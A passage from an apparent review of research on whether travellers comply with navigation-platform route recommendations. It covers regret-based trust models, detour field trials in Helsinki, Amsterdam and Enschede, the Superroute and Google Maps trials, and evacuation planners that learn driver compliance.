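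Zhu and Savla note that earlier experiments on correlated equilibrium mostly used games with two players and two actions. Participants were more likely to follow recommendations if they understood how the mediator chose them and trusted the other player to comply. Travellers also seem to think about whether others will comply. In a computer experiment, Han, Timmermans and colleagues (2008, *Route choice under uncertainty*) found that people who expected congestion treated a recommendation as a clue to where others would go, and guessed how many would comply.

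### Judging the platform by its past advice

The rating in the game stands in for a simpler way of deciding whether to trust a platform. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling*, model a population that travels repeatedly and sees the travel times on every road after each round. Regret measures how much longer the recommended roads took than the alternatives, averaged over everyone who received advice. With two roads, the regret in one round is

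u = (f₁ − f₂)(C₁ − C₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of travellers told to take each road, and C₁ and C₂ are the travel times. If m is the average of u over all rounds so far, together with a starting value, the share who refuse the advice in the next round is

θ = max(0, m)/m_max,

where m_max is a constant large enough to keep θ at or below 1. One traveller's bad trip affects compliance only through the average, much as one bad review affects a restaurant's score on Yelp. A bad round also matters less as the record grows longer.

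Zhu and Savla prove that the share of travellers who refuse the advice falls to zero, whatever its starting value, if the policy is obedient, the roads run separately between the same two places, road conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution each round, and travel times are polynomial functions of traffic. Under an obedient policy, average regret is zero or negative when everyone complies. Travellers who refuse slow down the roads they switch to, which makes the advice look better. The result also holds when some travellers receive no advice and choose their roads by forecasting what the platform's users will do.

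An original calculation shows that pooled regret is a weaker test than obedience. In the earlier congested example with D = 1, the first-best policy isn't obedient, because travellers told to take the safe road expect to do better on the risky one. When the risky road is good, half the travellers are told "safe" and lose 0.5 each, while the other half are told "risky" and gain 0.5 each, so u is zero. When the risky road is bad, both roads take 1 and u is again zero. The platform's record therefore looks acceptable, and everyone keeps complying. A traveller who tracked only the days when she was told "safe" would start to refuse that advice.

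The convergence proof doesn't extend to Li and colleagues' two-road model, where conditions persist from one trip to the next and the platform learns only from people who take the risky road. Zhu and Savla also assume that every road's travel time is published after each trip, which would reveal the information that Li and colleagues' platform needs to hide.

### Detours that help other people

A platform could instead ask travellers openly to take a slower road for the common good. Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, tried this in Helsinki and Amsterdam. They surveyed 66 drivers about an imaginary trip, and 36 drivers then used a navigation app that logged 452 real route requests. The app showed the fastest route and a longer one that avoided school zones or certain neighbourhoods, with travel times for both, and asked the driver to take the longer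 one.

The table compares what people said with what they did. It includes results that Vosough and Roncoli cite from an earlier field experiment in Enschede, which had 28 drivers and detours of two to seven minutes.

| | Said they would take the detour | Took it on real trips |
|---|---|---|
| Enschede | 57% | 31% |
| Helsinki | 93–98% | 47% |
| Amsterdam | 100% | 62% |
| Helsinki and Amsterdam, detours of up to 10% to avoid neighbourhoods | 98% | 57% |
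| Helsinki and Amsterdam, detours of up to 10% to avoid school zones | 98% | 60% |

People overstate their willingness to help, but many knowingly take a slower route without being paid. Drivers who took the detour lost an average of 3.7 minutes in Helsinki and 1.7 in Amsterdam. They had volunteered for the project, so they may be more public-spirited than most, and the Amsterdam average comes from only eight people.

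Drivers also refuse advice for reasons other than lost time. In Enschede, only 3 of 13 drivers gave lost time as their reason. In a laboratory study by Djavadian and colleagues, 21 to 28 per cent of the 25 participants complied, depending on the information they received. Drivers who knew the network tended to keep to their normal route and said they would leave it only if it was heavily congested. A platform can't remove this inertia just by making its advice better on average.

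The effect of detour size is clearer in surveys. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* found that compliance falls as the sacrifice grows. According to Vosough and Roncoli, 80 per cent of its respondents accepted a route that took 10 per cent longer, and compliance dropped sharply once the extra time passed 30 per cent. In Vosough and Roncoli's own survey, 6 per cent of drivers said they would add up to eight minutes to a 20-minute trip to spare certain neighbourhoods without payment, and 33 per cent said they would for one euro.

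The drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam knew what they were giving up, so their choices reflect altruism, which Li and colleagues assume travellers lack. Even modest altruism could help a platform that explores. In the earlier example with a safe road at 0.4, sophisticated travellers had reason to follow the advice once about 17 per cent of the others always did. Compliance rates on real detours are higher than that, but a driver who accepts three extra minutes to protect a school might not do so to collect data for an app.

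### Evidence from navigation services

The largest trial, held around Amsterdam in 2015, tested an app called Superroute, which almost 20,000 people used at least once. The app spread its users across roads with spare capacity, even if this made a trip up to three minutes longer. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) reports that drivers followed the advice they received on the road in about half of the 15,577 trips that the researchers could assess.

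That figure combines trips where the recommended route was the fastest with trips where it wasn't. It also counts drivers who would have taken the recommended route anyway, because the app couldn't record their intentions. However, 41 per cent of the 745 frequent users who answered a questionnaire said the app usually led them to take a different route from the one they had planned.

Compliance was slightly higher at the end of the trial than at the start, which Wilmink and colleagues suggest may be due to improvements to the app. People who disliked the advice may also have stopped using the app, since more than half of the participants used it only sporadically. Compliance among the remaining users could then rise even if bad trips had driven others away. To find out whether trust decays, a study would have to follow the same drivers before and after a bad recommendation, including those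 who quit.

Other field studies show why drivers leave the recommended route. Wilmink and colleagues describe a test in which 100 truck drivers left a navigation system's routes about 2.5 times a day on average, mainly because of travel time and how accessible the route was. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019), every participant deviated at some point, whether because roads were unfamiliar or seemed unsuitable for driving, because the route seemed impractical, or because the app's information didn't match what they saw. In the last case, drivers used outside information to judge the advice, like the traveller who can see the weather over the risky road.

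Google Research has tested coordinated routing on a much larger scale. For six months, it alternated between the usual Google Maps algorithm and one that steered trips away from selected congested stretches of road in ten US cities. Median speeds on those stretches rose by about 2 per cent, so some drivers must have followed the altered advice. But the new algorithm chose alternatives with similar travel times, so even selfish drivers had little reason to refuse them. The change in speed also doesn't show what share of drivers complied.

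### Nobody has tested hiding itself

None of these experiments or trials compares people who see only a recommendation with people who also see the reports behind it. In Zhu and Savla's game, the computer already knew the condition of the roads, so it never had to send anyone to find out. The app in Helsinki and Amsterdam showed drivers how much time they would lose. In Enschede, some drivers received only a recommendation and others received more information. According to Vosough and Roncoli, the extra information had no effect on compliance, but the experiment was small and its advice wasn't meant to make drivers test a road. The Superroute and Google trials changed which routes people were offered, but not how much of the underlying data they could see.

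A laboratory experiment could make the missing comparison, using the earlier example in which one trip reveals the risky road's condition. Every participant would learn the platform's rule and earn more for lower-cost trips. One group would see all past reports, while the other would see only the advice. Both groups should take the risky road after a trip shows that it is clear. When the platform wants to test the road at an expected cost of 0.605, the first group should refuse and the second should comply. If the second group also refused, the experimenters could ask whether its members had misunderstood the odds, distrusted the rule or disliked the risk.

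### Planners that learn who complies

A planner can also estimate how likely drivers are to follow each recommendation and adjust its advice accordingly, as in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025). In the paper's simulation, travel time was within 0.1 per cent of what a planner could achieve if it knew the true probabilities, but only 0.2 per cent shorter than under a planner that assumed everyone would comply. According to the paper, the benefit should be larger on more complex networks with more varied drivers.

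The evacuation planner that Guo and colleagues designed learns about compliance and road conditions together. A traveller in their model either follows the recommended route or takes a default route to the same destination. In their main simulations, the probability that she complies is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −0.20 − 2.00ΔT + 1.10F + 1.00τ − 0.70G.

ΔT is the extra time on the recommended route in units of 15 minutes, F is the traveller's familiarity with that route, τ is a score for recent advice and G is congestion. The planner has to estimate the coefficients from the routes people take. It learns nothing about compliance when it recommends the default route, because travellers take that route whether they follow the advice or ignore it. It therefore has to recommend some diversions to learn about people, much as Li and colleagues' platform has to explore to learn about roads.

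The score τ lies between 0 and 1. After each 15-minute period, its new value is 80 per cent of the old score plus 20 per cent of the share of diversions that were no more than 5 per cent slower than the default. If τ is 0.6, F is 0.5, and the recommended route is uncongested and as fast as the default, the chance of compliance is 72 per cent. After three periods in which every diversion is more than 5 per cent slower than the default, τ falls to 0.31 and the chance falls to 66 per cent. If the recommended route were instead 15 minutes slower, the chance would be 26 per cent with τ still at 0.6. The current delay therefore affects compliance much more than a short run of bad advice does, but only because of the coefficients Guo and colleagues chose.

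They tested the planner on part of the highway network in eastern Massachusetts, with four groups of simulated travellers, three routes per group and a three-hour evacuation. Across 1,000 scenarios, the total time with this planner averaged 3,317.5 hours, including penalties for people who hadn't reached safety. The best planner that considered only current departures averaged 3,504.5 hours, even though it was given the true coefficients for how travellers respond. Giving such a planner those coefficients, instead of having it learn them, saved only 24.5 hours, so planning ahead helped more than knowing exactly how people would respond.

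In a further test, the planner lowered its cost by 2.8 to 3.3 per cent, depending on its initial beliefs about compliance, by updating its beliefs and the score during the evacuation. Guo and colleagues switched all the updates on or off together, so the test doesn't isolate the value of learning about compliance.

These travellers judge the advice by its record and don't think about why the planner gave it. Li and colleagues' sophisticated traveller wouldn't lose trust after one bad test, because she already knows that about one in five recommendations of the risky road is a test. A traveller who relied on the score would lose some trust, so the platform would have to count that loss among the drawbacks of exploring. The loss might be tolerable, because in the two-road example with a safe road at 0.4, the risky road is the better choice on about 80 per cent of the trips for which the platform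 recommends it. If the safe road were the default and people kept complying, τ would average about 0.8 in the long run.
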